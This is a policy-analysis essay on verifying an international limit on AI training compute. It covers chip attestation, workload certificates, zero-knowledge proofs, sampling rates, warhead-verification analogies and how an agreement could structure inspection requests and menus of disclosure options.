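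According to the FAR.AI talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, processors and network chips can already produce signed reports proving to outsiders that they are, for example, real NVIDIA products with the latest security updates. A related feature, confidential computing, sets aside a sealed area inside the chip where a program can work on data that even the machine's owner cannot see. The signed report then also identifies that program.

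Two organisations that want to keep secrets from each other can use hardware attestation to run a test together. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on safety questions that nobody had used before. Attestation let both parties approve the test program before the encrypted questions and encrypted model weights entered a sealed area on Google's machines. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Baker and colleagues mention an earlier pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

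These were tests between cooperating organisations, and they examined how a finished model behaves. An arms inspector wants to know how much computation went into training and has to assume that the host will cheat if it can.

### From signed reports to a total

A report that a chip is running the agreed software does not show what work the chip did. Showing that requires the software to keep records. Baker and colleagues outline a way to do this with "workload certificates."

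When the host loads a job, it states in a fixed format whether the job will train a model or run a finished one, and where in memory the model weights and data will be. The system software checks this statement against the code and data that move through the chips. Checking only what enters and leaves the cluster would not be enough, because a host could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as ordinary output. When the job ends, the chips sign a certificate that ties the resulting model to the code and data that produced it. The certificate can also record the chip-hours used (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour).

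Certificates could contain hashes in place of the models and data, so the verifier would see how jobs connect without seeing what they produced. Suppose the agreement's threshold is 10^25 operations and a host splits a run into three jobs of 3, 4 and 4 × 10^24, each below the threshold. Each job after the first starts from the model the previous job produced, so that model's hash appears on both certificates, and the verifier can add up the chain to 1.1 × 10^25. The agreement would need to define a run as the whole chain, or a host could stay under the threshold by stopping and restarting.

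A host might also withhold a certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could count its certificates in storage that the host cannot edit. The verifier asks for a signed copy of the count and then for that many certificates. It can also compare the chip-hours on the certificates with the total the site must have used, and a large shortfall means that certificates are missing. Chips could also check that the others in the cluster are running the agreed software before they exchange data, so that a host cannot mix in chips that keep no records.

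Some of the site's work may not be AI, such as weapons simulations, which do not fit a form about model weights and training data. The software could try to recognise such jobs from their code or from how they move data, or the host could run them on ordinary processors. The latter suits a secretive state better, because jobs that don't use the AI chips need no certificate.

### Who holds the keys

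A hardware attestation is only as trustworthy as the companies that designed and made the chip. Anyone with a copy of the chip's private key can forge its reports, and a dishonest designer or manufacturer could compromise that key. The designer also normally has the power to approve the chip's system software, and whoever has that power can approve a version that keeps false records.

That is a serious problem between the United States and China. If an American data centre runs American chips, China would have to rely on reports from chips whose designer must obey American law. The United States would have the same doubt about Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre. With American chips in a Chinese data centre, the United States might believe the reports, while the Chinese host worried about what else the designer had built in. The same option could therefore be far more convincing at one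 country's sites than at the other's.

Baker and colleagues look for ways around this. The parties could cancel the designer's signing keys and let the verifier approve software instead. But the host would then depend on its rival for every software update, so requiring approval from both states seems more likely to be acceptable. To determine the correct measurements, the two sides could start up a chip together in a protected setting and record the result.

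The circuits could still contain a hidden flaw. To look for one, engineers would strip a random sample of chips layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the scans with the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, though a laboratory could save time by scanning different layers of identical chips at once. The designer would have to disclose closely guarded plans. Baker and colleagues think that a targeted search could find even some hidden analogue circuits, but it might miss the altered impurities that Cankaya describes, which leave the layout unchanged.

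Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Companies can fix some flaws with a software update, but usually not those in the hardware. NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

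Much of the difficulty comes from using the same chip to do the work and to report on it. The chip's designer wants speed and an early release, and security can interfere with both. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate monitoring devices, such as the network taps in Cankaya's design.

### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A verifier can check a zero-knowledge proof without trusting the machine that produced it, because a false calculation would fail the mathematical check. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ, without revealing which is red. The friend hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks Anna whether she swapped them. Anna can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if they were the same she would have to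 guess, and would get 20 answers right in a row only about once in a million attempts. After enough correct answers, the friend becomes sure that the colours differ without learning which ball is red.

The example has the three properties that define such a proof:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts it, with at most a tiny chance of error.
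- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of getting it accepted.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Formally, the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange alone, without the secret.

A failure of completeness is a false alarm, and a failure of soundness is a missed violation. Cryptographers can make both extremely rare. But soundness covers only the statement as written, and a violator can prove a true statement about doctored records, which is why the earlier worked menu gave the proof a missed-violation rate of 30%.

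For a training run, the host would publish hashes of four things: the starting weights (c₀), the training data (c_D), the code (c_K) and the finished weights (c_F). It would then prove this statement, in which H is the hash function and L is the threshold:

There exist weights w, data D and code K such that H(w) = c₀, H(D) = c_D, H(K) = c_K, H(Train(w, D, K)) = c_F, and Operations(D, K) < L.

The host proves that it has a starting model, a dataset and a program that match the published hashes. It also proves that running the program on the data turns the starting model into the finished one in fewer operations than the threshold. The verifier sees only the hashes, the threshold and the proof.

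This statement leaves out several facts that the verifier needs. The starting weights might already be the product of months of training, so the host must also prove that it generated them at random by an agreed method. The statement also doesn't establish when or where the run took place. A host could do a small lawful run elsewhere, or after the verifier asked, and provide a valid proof of that run. To prevent this, the hashes must be created during the eight weeks in question. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes creating them with network taps.

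An article in Lawfare suggests that privacy-preserving computation could let the United States and China check each other without revealing their secrets, because each could be certain that the other had run the right code on the right data. The mathematics can guarantee that the host used the data it committed to, but not that those were the right data, which depends on what happened at the facility.

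*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) deals with a similar difficulty. In one of its examples, an employer wants to check an AI system's conclusion, based on medical records, about whether an employee is fit for work. Calculation alone can't settle this, because someone has to ask a physician. In another, a company wants evidence that an AI-designed drug has the claimed properties, which takes a laboratory test. The equivalent in an inspection is a trustworthy measurement of how many chips the site had and how long they ran.

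### How much would the host have to prove?

Producing a proof of a computation takes far more computing than the computation itself, by a factor that depends on the proof method and the model. With an illustrative factor of 1,000, proving all of a run that kept a whole cluster busy for eight weeks would occupy the same cluster for about 150 years.

Sampling would reduce the computation needed for proofs. The host could commit to a saved copy of the model after every step of training, and the verifier could then pick steps at random for the host to prove. If the run had a million steps, proving 100 of them would take 10% as much computation as the run. Cankaya estimates that 10% is about the most that governments and companies would spend on monitoring.

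If the host had faked 5% of the steps, a sample of 100 would include at least one fake more than 99% of the time. If it had faked only ten steps out of the million, the sample would miss them all about 99.9% of the time. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might need only a few false steps, since it could join records from separate runs and leave a mismatch only at the joins. They recommend a low-compute test on every segment of the run and a thorough test on a few. Even then, the chance of missing a violation would depend on how well the low-compute test worked, and the check would lack the near certainty of a full proof.

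A host with trusted chips could prove something much smaller. It would keep its workload certificates secret and prove that the chips' signatures on them are valid, that none is missing from the count, and that no chain of jobs exceeds the threshold. Checking signatures and adding numbers takes very little computation compared with training a model. The verifier would learn that no chain exceeded the threshold without learning how many jobs the site ran or when. This partly addresses Daley's worry about what a rival could infer from a series of reports. Combining the two techniques this way is an extrapolation, and the proof would be no more reliable than the chips that signed the certificates.

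### Comparing warheads without seeing the design

Nuclear physicists have worked on a similar problem for longer. American and Soviet agreements mostly counted missiles and bombers rather than warheads, partly because nobody knew how to check a warhead without exposing its design. One proposed method compares the warhead with a "golden copy", an object that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspectors chose it at random from a deployed weapon.

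Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built and tested equipment for such a comparison. They fire pulses of neutrons through the object at a detector two metres away. Fast neutrons arrive before slow ones, so arrival time indicates energy. Uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, absorbs many of the neutrons that arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The equipment compares the count rate between 54 and 58 microseconds with the rate between 95 and 105 microseconds, where the uranium has no such effect. The ratio of the first rate to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises.

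The full pattern of arrivals could reveal a warhead's composition, so the circuit discards everything outside those two periods before anyone can record it. The two counts could still reveal something, so the host places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam for both objects. The inspectors cannot calculate how much uranium is in the warhead because they don't know how much is in the foil, but identical objects still give matching results.

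In the test, a plate of highly enriched uranium stood in for the golden copy and a plate of depleted uranium for a fake. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched plate and 0.482 for the depleted one, a difference of six standard errors. Repeated measurements of the enriched plate agreed with one another. Kowitt and colleagues wanted a method that accepts genuine objects, rejects fakes and protects the design. These properties are the physical counterparts of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

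To make the equipment easy to trust, they used only about 500 simple electronic parts, large enough for both sides to X-ray or cut open, and only 15 of these handle the raw signal. Kowitt and colleagues also describe a way to guard against rigged equipment, in which the inspectors supply n copies, the host picks all but two to take apart, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. They put the chance that rigged equipment gets through at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies, but this is the chance that two rigged copies both survive. If a single rigged copy could do the damage, the chance would be 20%, so the host should ask for more copies or test the last two against each other.

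The result is encouraging, but the method is still far from ready for use in a treaty. The plates had simple shapes, and nobody tested the equipment on plutonium or on a fake with a deceptive shape. The neutron source was so unstable that the main result relies on data from two good days. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state. Researchers in both rival states are interested, though, since a group at the China Institute of Atomic Energy has built on the same line of work.

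Attestation also compares against a golden copy, since the verifier checks a chip's measurements against those of the agreed software. That software need not be secret, which is an advantage over the warhead test. But a lawful training run has no golden copy, because lawful runs differ from one another. The verifier also needs to know whether a total is below a threshold, and matching a run to a standard object can't show that. As with warhead inspection equipment, rivals can more easily trust a circuit of 500 visible parts than a processor with billions of microscopic ones, however good the processor's security features.

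### Chips and hours that nobody declared

A chip that is missing from the inventory sends no report, and a run that the host never mentions needs no proof. Both options therefore cover only what the host has declared. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks, and a regime is about as strong as the task it does worst:

1. Confirm that the host did the work it declared.
2. Confirm that this work followed the rules.
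3. Confirm that no large undeclared work took place at known data centres.
4. Confirm that there are no hidden clusters.

A zero-knowledge proof can help with the first two. Certificates could help with the third as well, provided the verifier knows how many chips there were.

Suppose the data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing at most 10^15 operations per second. Over eight weeks, that gives 13.44 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly achieves about half of a chip's theoretical speed. At that rate, a forbidden run of 10^25 operations takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, so the host must explain at least 7.9 million. If a very skilled violator could reach 90%, the forbidden run would take only 3.1 million chip-hours, and the host would have to explain 10.3 million.

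The margin may have to be even tighter, because a state could do half of a forbidden run in unexplained hours at a known site and the rest at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each task at half the overall threshold. In this example, the host could then leave no more than about 1.5 million chip-hours unexplained, or 11% of the total.

Proofs have an extra problem here, because they count operations and the verifier needs to account for chip-hours. Suppose the host proves that it completed a lawful run of 4 × 10^24 operations. At half of theoretical speed, that run would take 2.2 million chip-hours. If the host's engineers managed only a quarter of theoretical speed, the run took 4.4 million, and an honest host has 2.2 million chip-hours it cannot explain.

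The verifier could assume that everyone runs at a quarter of theoretical speed, but three such runs would then account for 13.3 million hours, almost all the hours available in the eight weeks. A violator that worked at half of theoretical speed would finish them in 6.7 million hours and have the same number left over, enough for a secret run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume good performance and help less skilled hosts achieve it. If the verifier trusts the chips, certificates avoid the problem by recording the hours directly. Electricity meters on each server could provide an external check.

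Someone also has to establish that there were 10,000 chips and not 13,000. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, although the many chips already in use would be hard to trace. Inspectors could count the chips on site before any dispute arose. They would also have to return occasionally to look for signs of tampering, unless the chips' defences made it impossible. These options reduce the number of visits and can keep inspectors away during a dispute, but they leave no option for a state that will never admit foreign inspectors.

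Hidden clusters need a different remedy. One proposal is to build chips that stop working properly unless they regularly receive permission to continue, so a secret cluster would soon become useless. But whoever grants the permission could also shut down the other side's lawful AI work. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a small set of the host's own chips grants the permission and the verifier only watches. The verifier would learn that a cluster existed but could not shut it down.

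### What negotiators could offer now

The least technical options are the most mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits, whose creators judged the top level not yet feasible. That level combines short-notice inspections with attestation, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

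Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They consider whistleblower programmes and interviews almost ready, though they share the doubts about how well these would work against a determined state. They expect states to be able to get round checks based on chips or monitoring devices until research has made substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but as of early 2025 most of those problems had received little or no work. The grants they list come to $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025, not all of it for verification. They want pilot projects first, then attempts by the best available experts to defeat the systems, and only then mass production.

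The ratings below rest on those judgements and, for the two kinds of proof, on the reasoning above.

| Option | Could negotiators offer it now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking the layout | Yes | Inspectors must enter the site |
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Yes | Unknown success against a determined state |
| Attestation that chips are genuine and run agreed software | Yes, if the verifier trusts the chip's maker | Does not show training compute |
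| Attestation of training compute to a rival | No | Keys, hardware flaws and untested record-keeping |
| Proof that secret certificates add up to less than the threshold | As a pilot | Depends on trusted chips and a full inventory |
| Proof of an entire large training run | No | Amount of computation needed |

Adding an immature option can help violators avoid exposure, even though no state has to choose it. In the earlier model with the full menu, any penalty for refusing between 7 and 75 separated violators from compliant states. Suppose the parties add attestation, with a secrecy loss of 5, and a violator that can put pressure on its own chipmaker passes 80% of the time. Its expected loss from attestation is only 25, so it would choose attestation over refusing at any penalty above 25, including penalties such as 40 that worked before.

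The parties could instead write attestation into the agreement as an option that becomes available after experts from both sides have tried to defeat it and published how often they succeeded. Until then, a host could volunteer signed reports to help explain its chip-hours, but these would not be enough to answer the verifier's question.

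## Setting how demanding each option is

A violator willing to risk a check will choose the option that gives it the best prospects, however accurate the others are. In the worked model, full access misses only 5% of violators, but that doesn't matter if a violator can choose the proof and pass 30% of the time. Drafters can make the weakest option cover more records, combine it with another check, or remove it from the menu, but each of these changes also affects honest states.

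### How many records to check

Some options, like the supervised record check, test a random sample of records. Suppose a fraction f of the site's records would reveal the violation to anyone who examined them. The chance that n random samples all miss it is (1 − f)^n, so to find at least one with probability p the verifier needs:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 1% of the records would reveal the violation, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% would, it takes about 3,000. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3/f samples, where f is the fraction of records that would reveal the violation. A 99% chance requires about 50% more samples. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

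The violator partly controls f, however, which is the fraction of records that contain evidence of the violation. If the agreement fixes the sample at 300 records, a violator that can confine the evidence to 0.1% of its records has only a 26% chance of being caught. Drafters should therefore work out the smallest trace that a useful violation could leave, and sample the kind of record in which that trace is largest. For example, a host that joins records from separate runs may leave only a handful of mismatches among a million training steps, but every chip that did the work held part of the forbidden model.

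*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and that inspectors later examine randomly chosen chips. For a state with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, about 770 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. The same chance requires 60 inspections a year for a run 13 times larger, and about 24,000 for one the size of GPT-3, the 2020 language model. These figures apply to runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a fingerprint saved before a run crossed the limit doesn't show a violation. The parties can allow for this by halving the limit that inspectors use.

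Suppose a run at our 10,000-chip data centre continued for another 10^25 operations after crossing the threshold. Even at full theoretical speed, those extra operations would take about a fifth of the site's chip time over the eight weeks. Thirteen randomly chosen fingerprints would then have a 95% chance of including an incriminating one.

If a government won't let foreigners into the building, the scheme also lets the host remove the sampled chips' storage and send the chips to a neutral site. But the fingerprints are only as trustworthy as the software that makes them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* accepts that a state with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, and relies on inspectors to spot the damage afterwards.

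Bigger samples also find more innocent errors. Suppose one record in 10,000 fails to match for some harmless reason. An honest host has a 3% chance of at least one mismatch in 300 samples, but a 26% chance in 3,000. If the penalty for failing a check, F, is 100, treating every mismatch in the larger sample as a failure would add 26 points to the honest state's expected loss. The verifier could instead fail the host only if it finds at least two mismatches. That would cut the false-alarm rate to under 4%, but raise the chance of missing a violator whose trace fills 0.1% of the records from about 4% to 16%.

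It is better to have fewer harmless mismatches, most of which probably come from rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that rounding differences give a host a plausible excuse for a mismatch and may let it hide extra computation on a monitored machine. Statistical tests can limit this hidden computation but cannot eliminate it. If the verifier can repeat the calculation exactly, the host loses that excuse, and honest hosts have less to fear from a large sample.

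### Where the error rates would come from

The error rates in the worked model are invented, and real measurements are scarce. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) provides one of the few, from a test of whether electricity use reveals disguised training runs. With the best disguise, the missed-violation rate was about 14% after a day of monitoring.

Detection rates depend on who was trying to cheat and how. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by a single AI chip doing permitted work and built a detector that flags anything different. It caught almost all the disguised training, but when the reference recordings included some training, it could miss hidden training. A detection rate measured with honest recordings is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector would work if the operator supplied dishonest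 ones.

Cankaya points out that a state can also build a copy of the verification system and rehearse against it in secret. It would then use only the tricks that had worked reliably. The average success rate of all the tricks testers tried would therefore understate b, the missed-violation rate, so drafters should use the success rate of the best trick.

### Combining two checks

Suppose the parties require a host to pass both managed access and the proof. Managed access misses 20% of violators and the proof misses 30%. If the errors are independent, meaning that a violator who gets past the inspectors is as likely as any other violator to get past the proof, the combination misses 6%.

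That may well be false, because both checks rely on the host's records of the eight weeks. A violator that doctored those records before committing to them could pass both. Cankaya's system has the same weakness. It can evaluate evidence in an isolated room or with zero-knowledge proofs, but both methods draw random samples from the same stored commitments, so both would miss traffic that bypassed the network taps.

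Suppose there is a 15% chance that a violator doctors the shared records well enough to pass both checks, and that managed access alone still misses 20% of violators and the proof alone still misses 30%. The combination then misses about 16% of violators, instead of the 6% it would miss if the checks failed independently. In the worst case, every violator that gets past managed access also gets past the proof, and the combination misses 20%. The proof would then place another demand on the host without catching any more violators.

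Checks that look different can overlap heavily. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier that has a power meter and the host's declarations, and has already checked the number format the chips used. Repeating the declared work would let that verifier rule out almost nothing more.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent". The layers are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A flaw in a chip should not affect a whistleblower, so pairing a layer that relies on equipment with one that relies on people seems safest. Whistleblower programmes and interviews make a worse pair, because a small and loyal staff would defeat both.

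Two checks can also be harder to evade together than independent checks would be, if evading one makes the other harder to pass. The disguise that beat the power monitor one time in seven needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. At our data centre, a run of 10^25 operations normally takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, so the disguised version would take about 10.7 million, or 80% of all the chip time available in the eight weeks. A host that also had to account for its chip-hours would struggle to hide the extra use. Drafters should look for pairs of checks like this.

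Scher and Thiergart combine methods differently, using each one to account for a different part of the site's chip time. Suppose the links between 8,000 of the 10,000 chips have been too slow for a large training run since before the eight weeks began, and the other 2,000 could not complete the forbidden run in that time even at 90% of theoretical speed. The slow links rule out a large run on the 8,000 chips no matter how inefficient the declared work was, so inspectors don't have to explain every chip-hour. But the missed-violation rates don't multiply, because each chip faces only one check. If the part of the site under the weaker check is large enough for the forbidden run, a violator will do the run there.

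The order of the checks can matter too. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) finds that giving several tests in a fixed order is sometimes strictly better than other procedures. For a data centre, it seems sensible to ask for the proof before the visit, so that the host must commit to its account before it knows which racks and hours the inspectors will choose.

An honest state now has two chances to fail by accident, so its false-alarm rate rises to about 5%. The parties could instead flag a state only if it fails both checks. That would almost eliminate false alarms, but 44% of violators would pass.

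A better solution is to treat a split result, where a state passes one check and fails the other, as its own outcome. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, note that a combined test can have more outcomes than pass and fail. If errors are independent, about 5% of honest states and 38% of violators would get a split result, while 56% of violators and fewer than one in 1,000 honest states would fail both checks. A split result could lead to a further check, and a double failure to the full penalty.

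### A stricter menu in the worked model

Before removing an option, drafters should ask whether another option does the same job better. Ball and Kattwinkel compare two tests on accuracy alone by randomly changing some of one test's results until an honest state passes as often as it would on the other test. If violators then pass no more often than they would on the other test, the adjusted test is at least as good.

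Full access does much better than the proof on this comparison. If the verifier cancelled about 1% of full-access passes at random, honest states would pass 98% of the time under either option, but violators would pass about 5% of the time with full access and 30% with the proof.

Managed access and the proof are harder to rank. To raise the honest pass rate for managed access from 97% to 98%, the verifier would have to forgive a third of failures, and 47% of violators would then pass, against about 30% for the proof. To lower the proof's honest pass rate to 97%, the verifier would have to cancel about 1% of passes, and nearly 30% of violators would still pass, against 20% for managed access. Managed access is therefore more accurate at a 97% honest pass rate and the proof at 98%, so accuracy alone gives no reason to drop either. Full access is more accurate than both, but it exposes more.

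Now suppose the parties offer only full access or a combination of managed access and the proof. If the secrecy losses from the two parts add up, they total 30 for a secretive state and 9 for an open one. A secretive compliant state then expects to lose about 35 from the combination, including the risk of a false alarm. An open violator expects to lose 103 from the combination and 100 from full access. The penalty for refusing every option, R, must therefore be between about 35 and 100.

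The table compares this with the earlier menus. The last column again covers the state that objects to foreign software and counts the proof as a secrecy loss of 50.

| Menu | R must be above | R must be below | R must be above, if one state minds the proof at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access only | 61 | 100 | 61 |
| Full access or managed access | 28 | 84 | 28 |
| Full access, managed access or the proof | 7 | 75 | 28 |
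| Full access, or managed access and the proof together | 35 | 100 | 61 |
| The same, if the proof catches nobody that managed access misses | 35 | 89 | 61 |

The stricter menu allows a harsher penalty. With three separate options and R at 90, all 100 violators in 1,000 questions chose the proof, and about 30 passed. All 100 refuse under the stricter menu. A government planning a violation could expect to lose up to 100 once the verifier asks, compared with at most 75 under the three-option menu. Even if the errors of the two checks overlap completely, that limit of 100 falls only to 89.

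With the stricter menu, the penalty for refusing must be at least five times as heavy before every honest state will cooperate. An R of 10 was enough with three options, but it would now lead every secretive compliant state to refuse. More compliant states also fail a check, about 27 of 900 with R at 40, compared with 14 before.

The stricter menu also needs a heavy penalty for failing, with F above about 28. If F is only 20, no value of R separates the two groups, because a secretive compliant state expects to lose 31 and an open violator only 24. The three-option menu has no such minimum, so it suits rivals that can't threaten each other with heavy penalties.

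The state that objects to foreign software loses most from the change. It prefers full access, with a loss of 61, to the combination, with a loss of 80, so the stricter menu is no better for that state than full access alone. Combining options removes the choice that made the menu useful to unusual states. The parties could restore that choice by adding a second demanding pair that leaves out the proof, such as managed access with staff interviews, if testing showed that the pair missed few enough violators.

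Strict options can also stop states from signing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests, based on the history of arms control, that the strictest verification may make states less likely to comply. The parties should probably first decide the heaviest penalties they would really impose, then make the options only as strict as those penalties can support.

### Whether choosing a private option counts against a state

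A verifier also learns something from which option a state chooses. Suppose it sends 100 questions to 10 violators, 45 open compliant states and 45 secretive compliant states, and offers the original three options. If a clean result is worth 80 to a violator and R is 55, a violator expects to lose only 51 by choosing the proof. All ten violators therefore choose the proof, as do the 45 secretive states, while the open states choose full access.

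As in the earlier case where R was 90, violators make up 18% of the states that choose the proof but only about 6% of those that pass it. Since 10% of all the states questioned are violators, a state that chooses the proof and passes should be less suspect than it was when the verifier first asked.

Because 18% of the states that chose the proof are violators, a verifier might demand full access from all of them. A secretive compliant state would then refuse, since it would expect to lose 61 by granting access and 55 by refusing. The violators would refuse too. The verifier would then face 55 refusing states, 18% of them violators, and would know no more than it had learned from their choice of the proof. It would also lose the proof's results, which would have exposed seven of the ten violators.

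To prevent this, the agreement could say that a state's choice among the accepted options has no consequences, and that only refusing all of them counts against it. Once a state chose an option, only the result of that check would matter.

One objection to letting some states disclose less is that the verifier loses useful information. *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, by Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, makes this objection precise for American colleges that let applicants withhold their test scores. A college that required every score could reproduce the results of any optional policy by asking applicants whether they would have submitted their scores and ignoring the scores of those who said no. Having the scores therefore can't make the college worse off, and it can usually do better by using them. By the same reasoning, a verifier should demand full access from every state and promise to disregard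 whatever a state would rather have kept private.

The argument assumes that the applicant loses nothing by handing over a score. Dessein and colleagues note that a direct cost of submitting can reverse the result. Full access has a secrecy cost of 60 for a secretive state, and a rival's promise to disregard what it has seen would reduce that cost only slightly.

College admissions also show why the rule has to bind the verifier in advance. If a college cannot commit to a policy, silence unravels as it did for the five hosts, and every applicant ends up submitting scores. Yet 43% of students using the Common Application, a shared admissions form, withheld their scores in 2022–23. Dessein and colleagues think this may show that applicants believe colleges' promises not to penalise them for this. Rival governments would find each other's promises harder to believe.

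Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, make a more direct case for using less information than one has. They study decisions based on data that people can adjust, such as credit scores. People adjust their data more when decisions depend on it more, and some are better at it than others, so heavier reliance makes the data less informative. A decision-maker who kept updating the weight on the data to fit the latest evidence might settle at 0.7. In their example, committing to a weight of 0.6 makes decisions more accurate, even though the better data that results would justify 0.75.

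Frankel and Kartik's result supports giving a state's choice of option less weight than it seems to deserve, but 0.6 is still well above zero, so the result does not support ignoring the choice. The case for a weight of zero is practical. An inspected state can see whether any penalty followed its choice, but it cannot tell whether its rival gave the choice a weight of 0.6 or 0.7, and a rival could call almost any amount of suspicion modest.

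A harder case for the rule is a state that has accepted full access at one site nine times and then asks for the proof instead. Its government may have moved lawful military work there, or it may have started a forbidden run. The rule can prevent a formal penalty for the change, but the rival's intelligence agencies will still notice it, and may suspect a violation and watch the site more closely.

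The parties could reduce the suspicion by making the proof the normal response. If all 90 compliant states used it, the 10 violators would be 10% of those choosing it, the same share as among all the states questioned, so nobody could infer anything about a state's compliance from its choice. Each open state's expected loss would rise by only one point. With the stricter menu, making the combined check the normal response would raise it by eight points.

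The verifier can still use the pattern of results to improve the menu. If only honest states chose the proof, it would fail about one time in 50. In the example, it fails about 8 times in 55, which suggests that violators are choosing it and that the parties should make it stricter or lower R. But two rival states may exchange too few questions to reveal such a pattern, and would then have to rely on their own experts to test the options.

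If those tests led the parties to adopt the stricter menu, choosing the private option would no longer be suspicious in this example. With R at 55, every violator would expect to lose at least 96 from either option and would refuse both, so only honest states would choose the combined check.

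## Writing the offer and the deadlines into an agreement

If the procedure is loose, a violator that would fail every disclosure option can still escape detection by arguing about the terms until the computing run is over or the evidence is gone. The agreement therefore has to specify who may request a disclosure, how quickly the host must respond, and what the host must leave untouched until it does.

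### What sets off a request

MIRI has drafted two versions of a treaty to hold back superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Article X of the shorter version lets any member state request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If a majority of the Executive Council, which governs the treaty, approves the request, the host has 24 hours to open the site. No state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. The longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), has the same deadline and annual limit but requires a consensus of the Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

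On a council of two, a majority requires both votes, so it is the same as a consensus. The consensus rule has no exception for a member whose own site is under suspicion, so either government could veto an inspection of itself.

Another reason to avoid a vote is that governments have tended not to request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power behind it, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a piece for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. States could still request inspections, and the largest sites would still receive routine visits. In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power, which strengthens the case for an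 automatic trigger.

The trigger could be a number of unexplained chip-hours. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, the secretariat would send its question if more than about 1.5 million chip-hours were unexplained over the eight weeks. A host that deliberately stayed just under that figure would gain little, because the figure is already based on a very skilled violator that does half of its run elsewhere. If the parties set the trigger much lower, most questions would go to innocent hosts with untidy records, so a refusal would be weaker evidence.

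States should still be able to make requests on their own initiative, since an automatic trigger cannot react to a whistleblower's claims or to records that a host has convincingly doctored. A cap on the number of requests is a better safeguard than a vote, because the suspected state cannot use a cap to block a particular request.

### What the verifier has to show

The chemical treaty requires the accusing state to name the provisions it is worried about and to supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. An AI agreement can include the same requirement when the trigger is automatic, because the suspicious figures come from the host's own reports and the verifier reveals no secrets by showing them.

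Intelligence is harder to share, as critics of the Iran deal complained. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would make the problem worse, because the technical body that coordinates inspections must pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. An American report about a Chinese data centre would therefore reach Beijing, and the agency that wrote it would probably withhold the next one.

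The parties could instead appoint a neutral official to read the evidence and confirm that it concerns the site and dates in the request. The host would see only the site, the dates and the question. Being unable to answer the evidence would be a serious flaw in a criminal trial, but it matters less here because the host can clear itself by choosing an option, without rebutting anything. However, the official would be one more person whom an intelligence service could bribe or hack.

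The less a menu exposes, the less evidence a verifier should need to make a request. For example, a verifier that will accept a yes-or-no proof can reasonably ask with weaker evidence than one that insists on walking through the building.

### The offer and the host's reply

Neither of MIRI's drafts offers the host an alternative to opening the site for a challenge inspection. The closest provision, in the longer draft, covers routine monitoring and lets the technical body give sensitive facilities more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. But the technical body, rather than the host, makes that choice, and Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement might suffer if states thought the difference in treatment unfair. Giving every site the same menu and letting the host choose from it is easier to defend.

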